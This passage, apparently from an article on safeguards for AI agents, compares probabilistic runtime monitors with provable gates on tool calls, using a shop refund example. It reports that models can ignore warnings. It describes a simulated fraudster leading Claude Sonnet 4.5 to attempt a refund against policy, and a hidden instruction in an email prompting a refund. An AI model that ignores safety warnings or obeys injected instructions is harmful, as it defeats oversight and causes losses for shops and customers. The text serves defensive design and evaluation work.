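| Response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop below 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop below 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn below 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warning the model preserves much more of its usefulness than stopping it, but gives no guarantee, because the model can ignore the warning.

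The accuracy of the predictions also depends on the data. ProbGuard's designers learned each model from 30 runs, but they calculate that the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for estimates within 10 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. By the 3/n rule, an event that never occurred in 30 runs could still occur in about one run in ten. ProbGuard partly allows for this by giving every possible step a small probability, even if it has not occurred.

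More runs would not help if the model leaves out something important. The refund example treats a customer who has just arrived and one who has been demanding money for ten minutes as the same situation. If insistence makes the language model more likely to give in, the true risk with the second customer is higher than 14 percent.

Early warnings can be misleading too. In tests with driving software that does not use a language model, ProbGuard predicted one collision 38.66 seconds ahead, but at the setting used for that prediction it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At the setting with no false alarms, its earliest warning came 15.84 seconds ahead.

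ShieldAgent uses probability to estimate which rules are relevant to an action, and AgentGuard continually updates a probabilistic model of the agent while the agent runs.

### How much a guarantee about tool calls is worth

The argument for putting such guarantees first is that trial runs only estimate how often an agent fails with customers like those in the trial. An attacker can search for requests that make the agent fail, and the developer may replace the language model every few months. The proof about the refund gate still holds in both cases.

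In an example from Kamath and colleagues, a simulated fraudster asked for a credit card payment to be refunded to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund even though its instructions included the shop's policy. On 17 malicious retail tasks, the model caused harm more than 20 percent of the time without Agent-C and never with it. Seventeen trials without harm are, on their own, compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16 percent, so most of the assurance comes from the proof.

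The objection is that tool calls do not capture what people mean or want. Suppose that a verified customer asks for a refund in one conversation, while in another the customer asks only about delivery, but an email contains a hidden instruction to make a refund. If the agent makes the same calls with the same data in both, a gate that checks only the calls must either block the legitimate refund or allow the illegitimate one. Recording where each request came from would distinguish these two cases, but it would not distinguish a sincere request from a dishonest one. A rule about the order of calls also cannot detect a reply that misleads a customer about the right to return a faulty product.

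This objection limits what the gate can establish, but the gate is just as useful for stopping early refunds, the harm it was built to prevent. A program can prevent these completely because it only has to check the order of steps. Judging whether a reply is honest requires interpreting its meaning, so the developer has to rely on trials, human review or another language model, all of which can be wrong.

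A shop should therefore report the two kinds of evidence separately. It can prove that the agent never refunds a customer without successful verification, as long as every refund goes through the gate and the gate's code is correct. It can only estimate how often an impostor passes verification. If none of 1,000 simulated impostors passed, similar impostors probably pass less than 0.3 percent of the time. When the shop changes to a new language model, the proof still applies, but the shop has to repeat the trials with impostors.
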